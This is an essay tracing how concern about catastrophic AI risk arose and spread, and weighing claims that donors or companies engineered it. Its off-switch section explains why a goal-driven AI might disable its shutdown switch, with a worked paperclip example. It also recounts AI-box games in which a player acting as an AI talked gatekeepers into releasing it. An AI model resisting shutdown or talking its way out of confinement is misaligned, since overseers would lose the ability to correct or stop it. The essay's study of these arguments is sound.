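# How concern about catastrophic AI risk spread, and how much of the spread was engineered

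## What it means for a concern to be engineered or organic

Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that artificial intelligence (AI) causes mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. For decades hardly anyone discussed it outside a few mailing lists, blogs and academic circles. By the autumn of 2026 Canadian legislators had held hearings on it, and Donald Trump, the American president, had called fears of AI taking over the world a hoax. Some people think wealthy donors manufactured the concern, while others think it spread because people found the arguments and the technology convincing.

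The worry starts from superintelligence, meaning AI systems that vastly exceed human cognitive abilities. Gabriel Alfour, who helped found the campaign group ControlAI, told a Canadian House of Commons committee in December 2025 that such systems could out-compete people in scientific and military development. A supporter quoted in ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* adds that nobody knows how to control an AI that is far more capable than humans. If both points hold, people could not correct such a system once it began to pursue something they did not want. The argument does not depend on the AI being conscious or hating anyone. Max Tegmark, a professor who speaks for the non-profit Future of Life Institute, used the example of a zoo when addressing legislators in February 2026. Humans stand outside the cages because they are the smartest species on earth, Tegmark said, according to the transcript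 in openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #25 for Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics*.

Even the people who build AI disagree about how likely all this is. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, over half of whom gave at least a 10% chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, puts the chance that AI kills everyone at about 80%. Yann LeCun, who shared computer science's highest prize for work on the methods behind modern AI, is not worried.

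### The groups in the dispute

Two overlapping communities promoted concern about catastrophic AI risk early on. The rationalists gathered on blogs and forums such as LessWrong to study how to reason well, and many of them took up the arguments of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI. The Oxford philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord founded the other community, effective altruism, whose members try to do the most good per unit of effort. Some are also longtermists, who think that preventing extinction should come before short-term causes. Opponents call people in both communities "doomers", which Fortune's *David Sacks warns America could lose the AI race because of pessimism* (2026) defines as those who expect uncontrolled AI to leave humanity worse off.

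These people overlap with those who build and fund the AI companies. In a hostile account, Salon (2024) points out that people who feared advanced AI helped to found the leading companies, gave them early money and went to work for them. Talking Points Memo's *Who Is Behind the AI/Existential Risk Scare?* likewise finds rationalists and effective altruists throughout both the developers and the people sounding the alarm. Company staff therefore appear in this history as makers of the technology, critics of it, and quite often both. Some of them belong to the AI safety movement, meaning the researchers, organisations, donors and activists who work to reduce catastrophic AI risk.

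AI ethics researchers mostly study harms that AI already does, such as biased decisions about people. Many of them think that talk of extinction draws attention away from these harms. AlgorithmWatch makes a fairly mild version of this argument in its *Position Paper*. The organisation takes long-term risks seriously but objects to a sole focus on artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most mental work.

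The best-known donors to AI safety are Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Jaan Tallinn, who made a fortune from Skype. Moskovitz gives mainly through Open Philanthropy, which was renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Opponents of AI regulation also have backers. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) names the industry-affiliated groups Leading the Future and Innovation Council Action, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which funds some of the advocacy against regulation. Johnston, who is on the safety side of the dispute, concedes that plenty of well-funded groups are also working to publicize the risk.

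### The charge and the reply

In November 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, wrote on X that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" was behind Americans' distrust of AI. *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) describes the post as a claim that the distrust is manufactured, not organic. Sacks relied on the work of Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of tech culture who has mapped hundreds of groups concerned with AI risk, traced much of their money to a few donors, and concluded that the movement runs from the top down. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning. *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) reports that Sacks suggested someone had "orchestrated" the resignation. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026)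 reports that the wider administration was by then attacking effective altruism by name, and that critics called this a distraction from growing public concern.

The usual reply is that the warnings predate the funding. David Krueger, a machine learning professor in Montreal, gave it at the February 2026 hearing: "these concerns go back decades", and Krueger had worked in the field since before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. But the legislators had asked about companies that warn of their own products, so Krueger was rejecting a different accusation, that the warnings are a corporate publicity stunt. Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, makes roughly that accusation, calling the destruction of humanity by AI a story that the AI industry imposed. At least two groups are therefore accused of engineering the concern, donors who want AI restrained and companies that want to sell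 it, and evidence that clears one may have no bearing on the other.

Engineered spread here means spread that would not have happened, or not at that scale, without planned and funded promotion. Organic spread comes from people's own judgement, talk and experience. Both can happen in the same place. The New York Times' *From Indiana to Idaho, a Backlash Against A.I. Gathers Momentum* (2026) describes newcomers to the backlash who find established organisations with ties to effective altruism already there, some of them with money from Moskovitz or from Pierre Omidyar, the founder of eBay. The newcomers were angry without being paid to be, but it is much harder to say whether they would have got as far without the organisations.

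### Memes, genealogies and the truth of an idea

When we say an idea "spreads", we treat it as something that passes from person to person. In *The Selfish Gene*, Dawkins (1976) called this a meme, a unit of cultural transmission that people copy from one another by imitation. His examples include tunes, catch-phrases and ways of building arches. He expected the most successful memes, like the most successful genes, to last, to be copied often and to be copied accurately, none of which requires the idea to be true.

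Critics find the term "meme" loose, and Dawkins anticipated two of their reasons. One is that people rarely copy ideas exactly, and Dawkins admitted that he had altered the biologist Robert Trivers's ideas while passing them on. The other is that it is unclear what counts as one meme. If a tune is a meme, it is hard to say how many a symphony contains. As a working rule, Dawkins proposed counting two beliefs separately when some people hold only the first and others hold only the second. By that rule, "AI could kill everyone" is probably several memes. A person can believe that machines will outthink humans but doubt that they will escape control, or fear losing control to much cruder machines. A more important problem for the present dispute is that the word covers both repeating a slogan and spending a month checking an argument before accepting it. Sacks and Krueger disagree mostly about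 the difference between the two.

A genealogy of an idea is the documented record of who took it from whom and what they changed. Citations, letters and dated posts can disprove a claim that somebody invented the idea last year, and can show which parts of it are new. They are weaker evidence that one text derives from another. Dawkins guessed that the idea of a god arose many times independently, so two similar texts need not share a source. He also noted that most biologists probably learned Darwin's theory from later authors, so a writer may be heavily influenced by a text they never read or cited. A genealogy also cannot show why a particular reader was persuaded.

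Whether a concern was engineered or organic also doesn't tell you whether it is right. Judging a claim by its origin is the genetic fallacy. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that the fact that some wealthy people think a risk is serious "isn't an argument against it". A respectable pedigree doesn't show that a claim is right either. *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism* (Mueller, 2026) treats the warning's age as a reason to doubt it, placing it in a long line of failed prophecies that includes the British prime minister's forecast that the next war would wipe out European civilisation. Origins do have some bearing on trust. If an expert spoke only for a fee, listeners should stop counting that expert's word as evidence. They then have less reason to believe the claim, but this isn't evidence that the claim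 is false.

### Four questions in place of one

"Engineered or organic?" runs together four questions that need different evidence:

1. Who originated the idea?
2. Do the people who voice it believe it?
3. Who paid to amplify it?
4. Did the amplification change what others believed or did?

An invented case shows how much the answers can differ. A town lies below an old dam. In 1998 a retired engineer writes to the local paper that the spillway is too small for a big flood, then sells her house at a loss and moves uphill. Twenty-five years later, a construction firm that hopes to rebuild the dam sends half the streets in town leaflets that quote her letter. It also sets up a "residents' committee" without disclosing who funds it. The firm's manager has never thought about whether the dam is safe. That same month, heavy rain brings the water to within a metre of the top. The share of people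 who are worried rises from 20% to 50% in the streets that got leaflets, and from 20% to 49% in the streets that didn't.

The idea came from an unpaid expert who clearly believed it. The firm didn't believe it, but paid to amplify it and hid the payment. The leaflets account for about one percentage point of a thirty-point rise (30 minus 29), and the rain probably explains most of the rest. A reporter who found the firm's invoices would have a real scandal, but would be wrong to write that the firm had frightened the town. Judging whether the dam will hold requires studying its drawings and drilling into it.

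Both Sacks and Krueger could be correct, because Sacks's charge is about payment and effect, while Krueger's reply is about the concern's origin. This is one reason the exchange has lasted so long.

### What would count as evidence

Dated texts are the best evidence of where the concern originated. Alexander points to a 62-page record of a debate on AI safety strategy, dated 27 October 2013, whose participants included Yudkowsky and Dario Amodei. OpenAI was founded in 2015, and Amodei had no company of his own until Anthropic in 2021. Memoirs also help, though they deserve less weight because people write them afterwards. In *AI risk was not invented by AI CEOs to hype their companies*, a co-founder of the research project AI Impacts recalls about twenty worried people living in the southern San Francisco Bay Area in 2009, a year before DeepMind existed. This rules out the theory that chief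 executives made the idea up. It is weaker evidence against the theory about donors, which has to be tested with older texts. Tegmark's example at the Canadian hearing was Alan Turing in 1951. Evidence about origins also doesn't show how companies use the concern now. A reader commented under the AI Impacts co-founder's post that companies obviously did not invent the risk as hype, but may still be using it as hype.

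We can't observe belief directly, so the useful evidence is what people give up. Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, although by Alexander's account the refusal could have cost $2 million in equity. Risking a career is also evidence. Krueger told the Canadian committee that human extinction was a taboo subject for most of Krueger's time in the field, and that researchers feared for their careers if they raised it. A warning from that period is therefore better evidence of belief than the same warning now.

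It is harder to tell what company leaders believe, because saying that their product might end the world also advertises it. In the comments on *Is the AI doomsday narrative the product of a big tech*, one reader says the conduct of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, is consistent with hyping the risk while it attracted funding and playing it down later. Someone replying guesses that Altman did believe in the risk in 2015. Another approach is to compare people who have a stake with people who don't. Most of the researchers in the 2024 survey were academics without company ties, and Alexander argues that they are as concerned as the companies' own staff. This is decent evidence that salaries don't cause the belief, but it doesn't rule out the influence of donors' grants, which also reach universities.

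**Payment.** Grant databases, tax filings, lobbying registers and campaign finance disclosures show who funded what, but they can miss influence that isn't recorded under the donor's name. Coefficient Giving has written that its work in this area typically involves advising other donors, because policy groups benefit from funders who fit their politics and region. A list of one donor's grants may therefore understate the donor's influence.

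Astroturfing is paid activity disguised as spontaneous support from ordinary people, so proving it requires evidence of the disguise as well as the payment. Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars*, a partisan attack, accuses Humans First, a group that campaigns for AI safety among conservatives, of astroturfing. Johnston makes a similar accusation against the other side, after collecting over 10,000 tweets and finding that accounts tied to the White House, the AI industry and its political groups drove much of the September 2026 backlash. Those ties don't prove that anyone paid for a given post, and some of the heaviest posters had no known industry ties.

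In one person's case, payment can also suggest that a concern is engineered while belief suggests that it is organic. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, accepts that Coxon's fear "seems heartfelt", but complains in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026) that an organised network planned the publicity.

**Effect** is the hardest of the four to establish, and accusers most often take it for granted. Sacks cited polling in which 83% of respondents in China, compared with 39% in the United States, thought that AI's benefits outweigh its harms, and he attributed the gap to "propaganda money". But the two countries also differ in their press, politics and recent economic history, and a comparison at a single moment can't separate the effects of these from the effect of the donations. Adelstein raised another difficulty with Roytburg, which is that most people's fears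 about AI are about cheating, bias and lost jobs, not the fears that the donors paid to spread.

Comparing opinion before and after a campaign is better if there is also a group the campaign did not reach, like the streets without leaflets. Without one, researchers can mistake the effect of a flood or a news story for the effect of the campaign. A randomised test is better still. Researchers choose at random who sees a message, so that the two groups otherwise differ only by chance, and then compare their answers. Such tests usually measure how one viewing affects a person within minutes or days. They could largely miss the effect of a campaign that works through years of repetition or by persuading journalists, even if that effect is large.

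It also matters which effect one looks for. Agenda-setting is influence over which issues people think about, rather than what they think about them, so a campaign might put AI on the front page without changing anybody's view of it. Other influence bypasses the public. An epistemic community is a network of experts who share values, methods and standards of evidence and who advise policymakers. Its members can change a law that most voters never hear of. Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on AI grants at Open Philanthropy, thinks this second kind of influence has done more. In a forum post, *lukeprog's quick takes*, he credits most of the concrete progress on worst-case AI risks, such as export controls on chips and the network of government AI safety institutes, to dozens of people who worked for years mostly behind the scenes. He adds that many of them had read the early writings on AI risk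 long before.

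## Where the arguments about catastrophic AI risk came from

The idea that machines might displace people is older than the computer. On 13 June 1863, The Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter signed "Cellarius". The writer was Samuel Butler, an Englishman who had recently read Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. According to *Babbage Meets Darwin*, Butler had published a dialogue about Darwin's theory in the same newspaper the year before.

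In his satirical letter, Butler describes machines as a new kingdom of life, in which small watches descend from bulky medieval clocks. He argues that people are breeding their own successors and will end up in the position horses and dogs are in now. The machines will treat people kindly because they need people to feed, repair and reproduce them. Butler then calls for the immediate destruction of every machine, and adds that if this is impossible, humanity is already enslaved. Later versions of the argument depend on machines having wants, which Butler's machines lack.

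### From Butler to Bostrom

Butler reworked the letter into his novel *Erewhon* (1872), which Alan Turing, the mathematician who laid the foundations of computer science, read in his teens. This is the best-documented early link. *Irony with a Point* (Gonçalves, 2023) notes that Turing listed the novel's chapters on machines in the bibliography of his 1950 paper on machine intelligence. Turing's mother thought the book may have set him thinking about building such a machine. In a 1951 talk, Turing cited *Erewhon* when he predicted that machines would at some stage "take control".

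Turing replaced Butler's steam engines with digital computers that learn. He said they might pull ahead quickly because they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. In a BBC broadcast in 1951, he said the danger, if it came at all, would come "within the next millennium". Gonçalves reads these remarks as satire aimed at intellectuals who feared for their status, but thinks Turing sincerely believed the machines were possible. So Tegmark was right to tell the Canadian committee that Turing had raised the possibility in 1951, but Turing was not campaigning against it and wanted people to build the machines.

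Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, also took the idea from Butler. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he names Butler, though not Turing, and complains that people dismissed Butler's prediction because they assumed a machine can only do what its maker put into it. His counterexample was a checkers program that could beat its programmer after 10 to 20 hours of practice.

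Wiener's new idea was that the danger lies in the instructions given to a machine. A bottle factory programmed for maximum output could bankrupt its owner by making bottles that nobody will buy. A machine trained on war games with badly chosen rules for victory might win on points in a way that destroys the country. Wiener wrote that people had therefore better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine" is the one they really want. AI safety researchers now call this the alignment problem.

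Irving John Good, a statistician who had broken codes alongside Turing during the Second World War, supplied the idea of runaway growth in machine intelligence. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one. Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

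Good favored building the machine, and his article opens by saying that human survival depends on doing so early. He put its worth at a "megakeynes", a million times the value to the world of the economist John Maynard Keynes, which another writer had estimated at £100 billion or more. That comes to at least £100,000 trillion, although Good conceded that the value might be negative. He worked with Turing and may well have discussed all this with him, but that does not establish which ideas came from whom. Good did acknowledge a debt to science fiction, where he said writers made the point about control far more often than anyone did elsewhere.

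Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science fiction writer, turned Good's idea of an intelligence explosion into a warning. In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, Vinge lists a January 1983 column in Omni magazine as his first printed piece on the "Singularity", but the influential version was an essay he presented at a NASA-sponsored symposium in 1993. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) finds that the essay draws heavily on Good. The word "singularity" came from the mathematician John von Neumann, who had used it in the 1950s for a point at which technological progress becomes incomprehensibly fast. Vinge added that the singularity could bring the "physical extinction of the human race" if nobody could prevent or confine it. The futurist Ray Kurzweil accepted most of the same premises, but he looked forward to the singularity, which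 he predicted for 2045.

In the 1990s much of the discussion took place on the Extropians mailing list, a forum for people who hoped technology would remove the limits on human life and intelligence. Members debated Vinge's singularity for about two weeks in September 1998. Yudkowsky and the Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom both posted there. In 2001 Yudkowsky started his own list, SL4. The name was short for "Shock Level 4", the top of his scale of how startling an imagined future is. The archives of these lists are better evidence of influence than similarities between published papers, because they show people replying to each other by name.

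Yudkowsky also informally tested whether people could keep a dangerous AI confined. He played an AI sealed inside a computer and tried, by typed conversation, to persuade a volunteer gatekeeper to release him. The online chronology *Timeline of AI safety* records that the gatekeeper gave in in each of the first three games, two in 2002 and one in 2005. Three games are weak evidence about real systems, but participants could no longer take it for granted that confinement would work.

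Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI* (2001) treated the choice of an AI's goals as an engineering problem to be solved before the AI existed. Burden et al. see his work as the point where speculation about the future gave way to decision theory, the mathematical study of how an agent should choose. His "default scenario" was Good's intelligence explosion, with a single self-improving AI gaining nearly absolute physical power. He thought at the time that people could control it if they built it to be benevolent. In 2004 he proposed that such an AI should carry out what humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster, wherever those wishes agreed. He has since called most of his work from before 2002 obsolete.

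Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) gathered these ideas and added several more. One was the orthogonality thesis, which holds that any level of intelligence can go with any goal, so greater intelligence does not guarantee better goals. Another was "perverse instantiation", where a system achieves its goal in a way nobody intended. In Bostrom's example, which goes further than Wiener's bottle factory, a machine is told to make exactly one million paperclips and then stop. It can never be completely certain of its count, so it has a reason to keep counting, and in the extreme case to turn the planet into equipment for counting paperclips.

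Critics of the argument give much the same account of its origins. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) calls the fear of extinction an ideological distraction. Yet he traces two prominent warnings of 2025, *AI 2027* by Kokotajlo and colleagues and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, to the same line of thinkers from Good to Bostrom.

### People who got there separately

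Wiener's warning about purposes closely resembles Yudkowsky's but probably wasn't its source. When Jonah Sinick pointed out the overlap in 2013, in the LessWrong post *Norbert Wiener's paper "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation"*, he wrote that he was "struck" by it, which suggests that the forum's regulars hadn't thought of Wiener as an ancestor. Sinick compared passages and showed that they were similar, but he didn't show that one drew on the other. Three years later, Allan Dafoe and the computer scientist Stuart Russell credited Wiener with having stated the problem clearly in 1960. The movement seems to have adopted Wiener after it had developed its own version of the argument.

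Richard Posner, an American legal scholar, is a stronger case of independent invention. He discussed the risk at some length in *Catastrophe* (2004). *Timeline of AI safety* quotes the judgement of Yudkowsky's own institute, which had no obvious motive to give away credit, that Posner's analysis appears "intellectually independent" of Yudkowsky and Bostrom. Posner worried about machines that become self-aware and refuse to take orders from a less intelligent species. This differs from Yudkowsky and Bostrom's argument on a point that a copyist would probably have kept.

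The chronology lists others whose sources are less clear. In 1966 Cecil Maxwell argued that countries would have to hand decisions to machines or be dominated by countries that had done so. In 1979 the computer scientist Edward Fredkin described the difficulty of matching a smarter machine's goals to those of humans. If several people reached parts of the argument without reading each other, it is probably a fairly natural conclusion for anyone who takes intelligent machines seriously. That makes it less likely that a single person, paid or unpaid, invented it.

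### How the argument about the off switch changed

Campaigners today often say that an AI would resist being switched off because it has a goal. This argument developed over about sixty years, and several people now regarded as early sources for it did not believe it.

In 1951, Turing supposed that people might keep thinking machines in their place "by turning off the power at strategic moments". His only worry in that case was that humans would still feel greatly humbled.

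Wiener's switch also works, but the operator reaches it too late. A machine that handles information faster than people can follow may do damage before anyone knows there is a reason to stop it. Wiener compared this to the sorcerer's apprentice, who enchants a broom to carry water and nearly drowns before his master returns, though the broom does nothing to defend itself. Wiener came closer to the modern claim when he compared machines to slaves and wrote that complete subservience and complete intelligence "do not go together", but he was generalising from human slaves, not reasoning from the machine's purpose.

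Good mentioned a story in which a machine refuses an order to design a better machine because it doesn't want to lose its job. Its motive is egotism, a human trait that the story's author gave it. In Thomas Ryan's 1977 novel *The Adolescence of P-1*, a program gathers resources, protects itself and fakes its own death.

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that systems pursuing almost any goal will tend to preserve themselves, acquire resources, improve themselves and resist changes to the goal, because each of these helps them achieve it. The argument doesn't require a machine to have human motives such as fear of death, or to feel anything. In an invented example, a machine's only aim is to finish a batch of paperclips. It estimates an 80% chance of success if it leaves its off switch alone, since the operators might use it, and 99% if it disables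 the switch first. If it just picks the option with the better chance, it disables the switch. It would do the same with those odds if its aim were to cure cancer.

The argument now depends on the assumptions that the system chooses actions by their expected effect on a goal, that it understands what the off switch does and can interfere with it, and that nothing in the goal counts against interfering. Neither Turing nor Wiener assumed all of this.

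Bostrom adopted Omohundro's drives and called the general pattern "instrumental convergence". He argued that the paperclip machine's operators would try to stop it once they saw what it was doing, so it would have a reason to act against them in advance. The orthogonality thesis answers the objection that a machine clever enough to outwit its operators would also be wise enough to drop such a silly goal.

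Soares and colleagues examined whether designers could make a machine value being switched off. If the system values shutdown less than carrying on, it resists, and if it values shutdown more, it has a reason to make people press the button, perhaps by behaving badly. Burden et al. report that a system designed to be indifferent is drawn to take large risks and to force a shutdown in all but the best outcomes. The argument had shifted from the concern that people might react too slowly to the claim that they don't know what goals to specify.

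The argument's weak point is its picture of an AI as something that maximises a number. Burden et al., who are sympathetic, note that humans are generally intelligent without obviously behaving that way, and that it is unclear whether advanced AI would. In *Insidious Imaginaries* (2025), the artist and scholar Dejan Grba sees no reason to think that software built for one purpose would adopt domination as its ultimate purpose. This does not answer Omohundro and Bostrom, because in their argument control is only a means to whatever the system was already doing. The objection works much better against looser versions of the argument.

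Such versions are common, even in academic journals. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in *AI going rogue?*, searched two scholarly databases, found 233 entries on AI and existential risk, and narrowed them to 81 peer-reviewed papers. A considerable share of these tied loss of control to consciousness, sentience or similar inner states. In one, the AI develops motivations as it becomes aware of its "own mortality". Omohundro had made such inner states unnecessary to the argument in 2008, but people passing it on have put them back, an example of the imperfect copying that Dawkins described.

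### Which came first, the ideas or the money

*Timeline of AI safety* and Burden et al. supply most of the dates needed to compare the texts with the first organisations and donors.

| Year | Ideas | Organisations and money |
|---|---|---|
| 1863–1993 | Butler, Turing, Wiener, Good, Vinge | No organisation devoted to the subject |
| 2000 | | Yudkowsky and Brian and Sabine Atkins found the Singularity Institute |
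| 2001 | *Creating Friendly AI* | |
| 2003 | Bostrom's first paperclip example | |
| 2005 | | Bostrom founds the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford |
| 2008 | Omohundro's drives | By 2012, Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn are key funders |
| 2014 | *Superintelligence* | |
| 2016 | | Open Philanthropy makes AI safety a focus area |
| 2017 | | Open Philanthropy grants $30 million to OpenAI and $3.75 million to the former Singularity Institute |

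Until 2006, the Singularity Institute's stated mission was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". Brian and Sabine Atkins, who provided its early money, were if anything trying to bring the technology about sooner, rather than to fund warnings about it. The institute turned to the dangers gradually, and Burden et al. could not establish exactly when.

This order of events rules out donors as the source of the basic ideas. Machine takeover, machines given a badly chosen purpose, the intelligence explosion and extinction through the singularity were all in print by 1993, before Thiel, Tallinn or Moskovitz funded any work on AI risk. The timing also shows that Open Philanthropy, the funder critics name most often, did not commission the modern synthesis, which came out two years before Open Philanthropy made the subject a priority.

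The dates are less helpful with the later texts. Omohundro and Bostrom wrote when there were already institutes, meetings and a few rich donors, and *Superintelligence* came from a research centre that Bostrom had been running for nine years. Funding may well have given some people time to refine the argument while others with different worries went unfunded. The dates are even less helpful in explaining why the concern spread. For 35 years after Good published, hardly anyone outside science fiction and a few futurist circles took up the idea of an intelligence explosion. Perhaps it needed backers, or computers good enough to make it seem relevant. Both arrived after 2000, so we can't tell from the dates which mattered.

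### The TESCREAL genealogy

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for work on AI ethics, and the philosopher Émile Torres give a very different account. In a 2024 paper, they trace both the AI safety movement and the leading AI companies to a cluster of ideologies they call TESCREAL. The letters stand for transhumanism (using technology to enhance human bodies and minds), Extropianism (the optimistic, largely libertarian transhumanism of the mailing list), singularitarianism, cosmism (which looks to humanity's spread through space), Rationalism, Effective Altruism and longtermism. *Whose Safety?* (2026), which endorses the thesis, summarises its two main claims: the cluster continues a second wave of eugenics, and, like Christianity, it offers a choice between utopia and apocalypse.

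There is good evidence for the recent half of this history. Torres, who spent ten years in the movement and worked on AI safety, said in an interview with Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg had a fairly extensive history in these circles before they co-founded DeepMind, and that effective altruism and transhumanism heavily influenced OpenAI and Anthropic. *Timeline of AI safety*, which is not hostile to the field, also describes it as closely tied to transhumanism from 2000 to 2012. Bostrom's 2002 essay on existential risk is also consistent with this history, since according to Grba it counts a failure to reach technological maturity as an existential catastrophe alongside extinction.

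The link to eugenics is older and weaker. Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, was a prominent eugenicist, and the wish to improve the human stock resembles the wish to engineer better humans. This may explain a good deal about the utopian side of the movement, but it explains much less about the fear of AI. No step in the off-switch argument requires believing that some people are worth more than others, and a reader could accept every step and still find human enhancement repellent.

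That is the reason for the charge of guilt by association. Shared mailing lists and intellectual ancestors show that people met and read each other, and may reveal a common blind spot. But it doesn't follow that everyone in the network holds Huxley's views, or that an argument made there is wrong. *Whose Safety?* argues that the "humanity" these thinkers want to save leaves out Black and marginalised people. That criticism of their priorities deserves an answer whatever one thinks of the genealogy.

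Another difficulty is that some people who worried about these risks fit none of the labels. Wiener warned about misdirected machines decades before Extropianism, the rationalist community, effective altruism or longtermism existed, and Posner seems to have reached his worries from outside them. Membership in the cluster is also a poor guide to whether somebody is worried, since it includes both Kurzweil, who looks forward to the singularity, and Yudkowsky, who expects it to kill everyone.

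Jacob Metcalf, who co-edited the journal issue in which the paper appeared, told Hendrix that earlier reviewers had faulted papers in the collection for being too negative or for generalising about people. Metcalf answered that the papers rest on historical and sociological evidence. Torres defends the thesis by arguing that profit explains why Google, Microsoft and Amazon invested billions, but not why the founders started these companies, which can only be understood by knowing what they believed. Torres also thinks it almost certain that AGI would not be a topic today if these ideologies had never existed.

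The narrower claim is persuasive, particularly about DeepMind. The broader one is hard to reconcile with the work of Turing and Good, who had discussed machines that could match or exceed human ability by the mid-1960s. Even if Torres is right about the founders, the account describes people who believed something, told their friends and built institutions around it. Most movements begin this way, and it does not amount to engineered concern. Bareis and colleagues class the TESCREAL paper as a "normative mapping" of ideologies and complain that such work does little to examine whether the predicted futures are plausible.

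### Science fiction and religion

Other critics trace the fear to science fiction. Grba describes how science fiction and computer science influence each other, and argues that the fiction makes certain ideas feel established whether or not they are valid. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* places today's forecasts in a tradition that includes Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics and HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. *Orga is not Mecha* argues that people in the AI industry dread autonomous machines as a way to avoid facing their responsibility for environmental and social damage.

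The arguments did draw on fiction, and the main writers who developed them said so. Turing cited a satirical novel, Good recommended taking science fiction seriously, and Vinge wrote science fiction himself. Wiener drew on the *Arabian Nights* and "The Monkey's Paw", a tale in which a father wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death. But Wiener used these tales to illustrate a point he had also made about checkers programs and factories, so the point doesn't depend on them. The psychological diagnosis is much harder to assess, because nobody has said what evidence would count against it.

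The case that these arguments have religious roots rests mostly on resemblance. The astronomer Martin Rees compared belief in the singularity to belief in the Rapture, when some Christians expect to be carried up to heaven. In *The AI Apocalypse*, Thelot (2026) finds a dream of escape from the mortal body in Kurzweil and in the roboticist Hans Moravec. The comparison fits those two fairly well, since both promised a kind of paradise, but it fits Wiener badly, since he asked only for caution about what people put into machines. Resemblance is also weak evidence of descent, as the overlap between Wiener and Yudkowsky showed, and nobody has produced citations or letters showing that the arguments came from religious sources.

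Grba's more interesting suggestion is that consuming a lot of science fiction narrows what researchers can imagine. The review by Bareis and colleagues offers some support, since few of its 81 papers considered infrastructure, politics or the power of large technology companies. However, the reviewers had searched for phrases such as "human extinction" and "rogue AI", which tend to turn up papers about rogue machines, so the search probably explains part of that gap.

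## How beliefs spread between people: the main models

Good's idea of an intelligence explosion was in print for 35 years before many people took it up. Economists and sociologists have several models of how a belief or habit can stay rare for a long time and then spread quickly, developed mostly with riots, farming methods and revolutions in mind. Every model leaves out a good deal, but they are useful here because they have different implications for what a planned campaign can achieve, and because they show that some supposed signs of manipulation also appear when nobody is manipulating anything.

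### Information cascades

In an information cascade, people copy the choices of those before them because those choices outweigh their own evidence. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) showed that sensible people can do this and still end up wrong.

In the basic model, people decide one at a time whether to adopt something. At first, adopting is equally likely to be right or wrong. Each person gets a private clue that points to the correct choice with probability p, which is greater than one half. Everyone can also see what earlier people chose, but not their clues. Anyone who finds the evidence evenly balanced flips a coin.

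The first person has only their own clue and follows it. The second person can infer that clue from the first person's choice. If the second person's own clue agrees, they make the same choice. If it disagrees, the two clues cancel out and the second person flips a coin.

Suppose p is 0.7, the first two people both adopt, and the third person's clue is against adopting. The third person knows that the first clue was favourable and that the second probably was too, although the second person may have had an unfavourable clue and adopted on a coin flip. Adopting is still about 57% likely to be right, so the third person adopts. They would also have adopted with a favourable clue, so the fourth person learns nothing from the third choice. The fourth person is therefore in the same position as the third, and so is everyone afterwards. If the first two people choose differently, their choices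 cancel out and the third person is in the same position as the first.

To find the chance that the crowd ends up right, suppose that adopting is in fact correct. The first two people then do one of the following:

- Both adopt, with probability p² + p(1 − p)/2 = p(p + 1)/2.
- Both reject, with probability (1 − p)² + p(1 − p)/2 = (1 − p)(2 − p)/2.
- They split, with probability p(1 − p).

A split just restarts the process with the next two people. The long-run chance of a correct cascade is therefore the chance that a pair both adopt, divided by the chance that a pair doesn't split, which is 1 − p + p²:

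p(p + 1) / (2(1 − p + p²))

If each person's own clue is right 70% of the time (p = 0.7), the first pair both adopt 59.5% of the time, both reject 19.5% of the time and split 21% of the time. The formula gives 0.595/0.79, so the crowd settles on the right choice about 75% of the time. Someone who ignored everybody else would be right 70% of the time, so a million people who watch each other do only about five percentage points better. They would almost certainly find the right answer if they pooled their clues.

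Such crowds change their minds easily because they rely on the evidence of the first few people to join, however many follow. A single public clue, slightly weaker than one person's private clue, can be enough to make people use their own evidence again. Bikhchandani and colleagues offer a possible example from a New Mexico village, where 84 growers could plant a hybrid corn that yielded three times as much as the old seed. The share who planted it rose from zero in 1945 to 60% in 1947, then fell to 3% by 1949 because the villagers had decided it tasted worse.

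The model also suggests that a campaigner should spend money persuading early community leaders and leave the rest to copy them, because if the best-informed person decides first and everyone knows it, all the others follow. But chance can produce the same result. The economists write that "it can be futile to seek grand causal forces" when mass behaviour grows out of accidental early choices.

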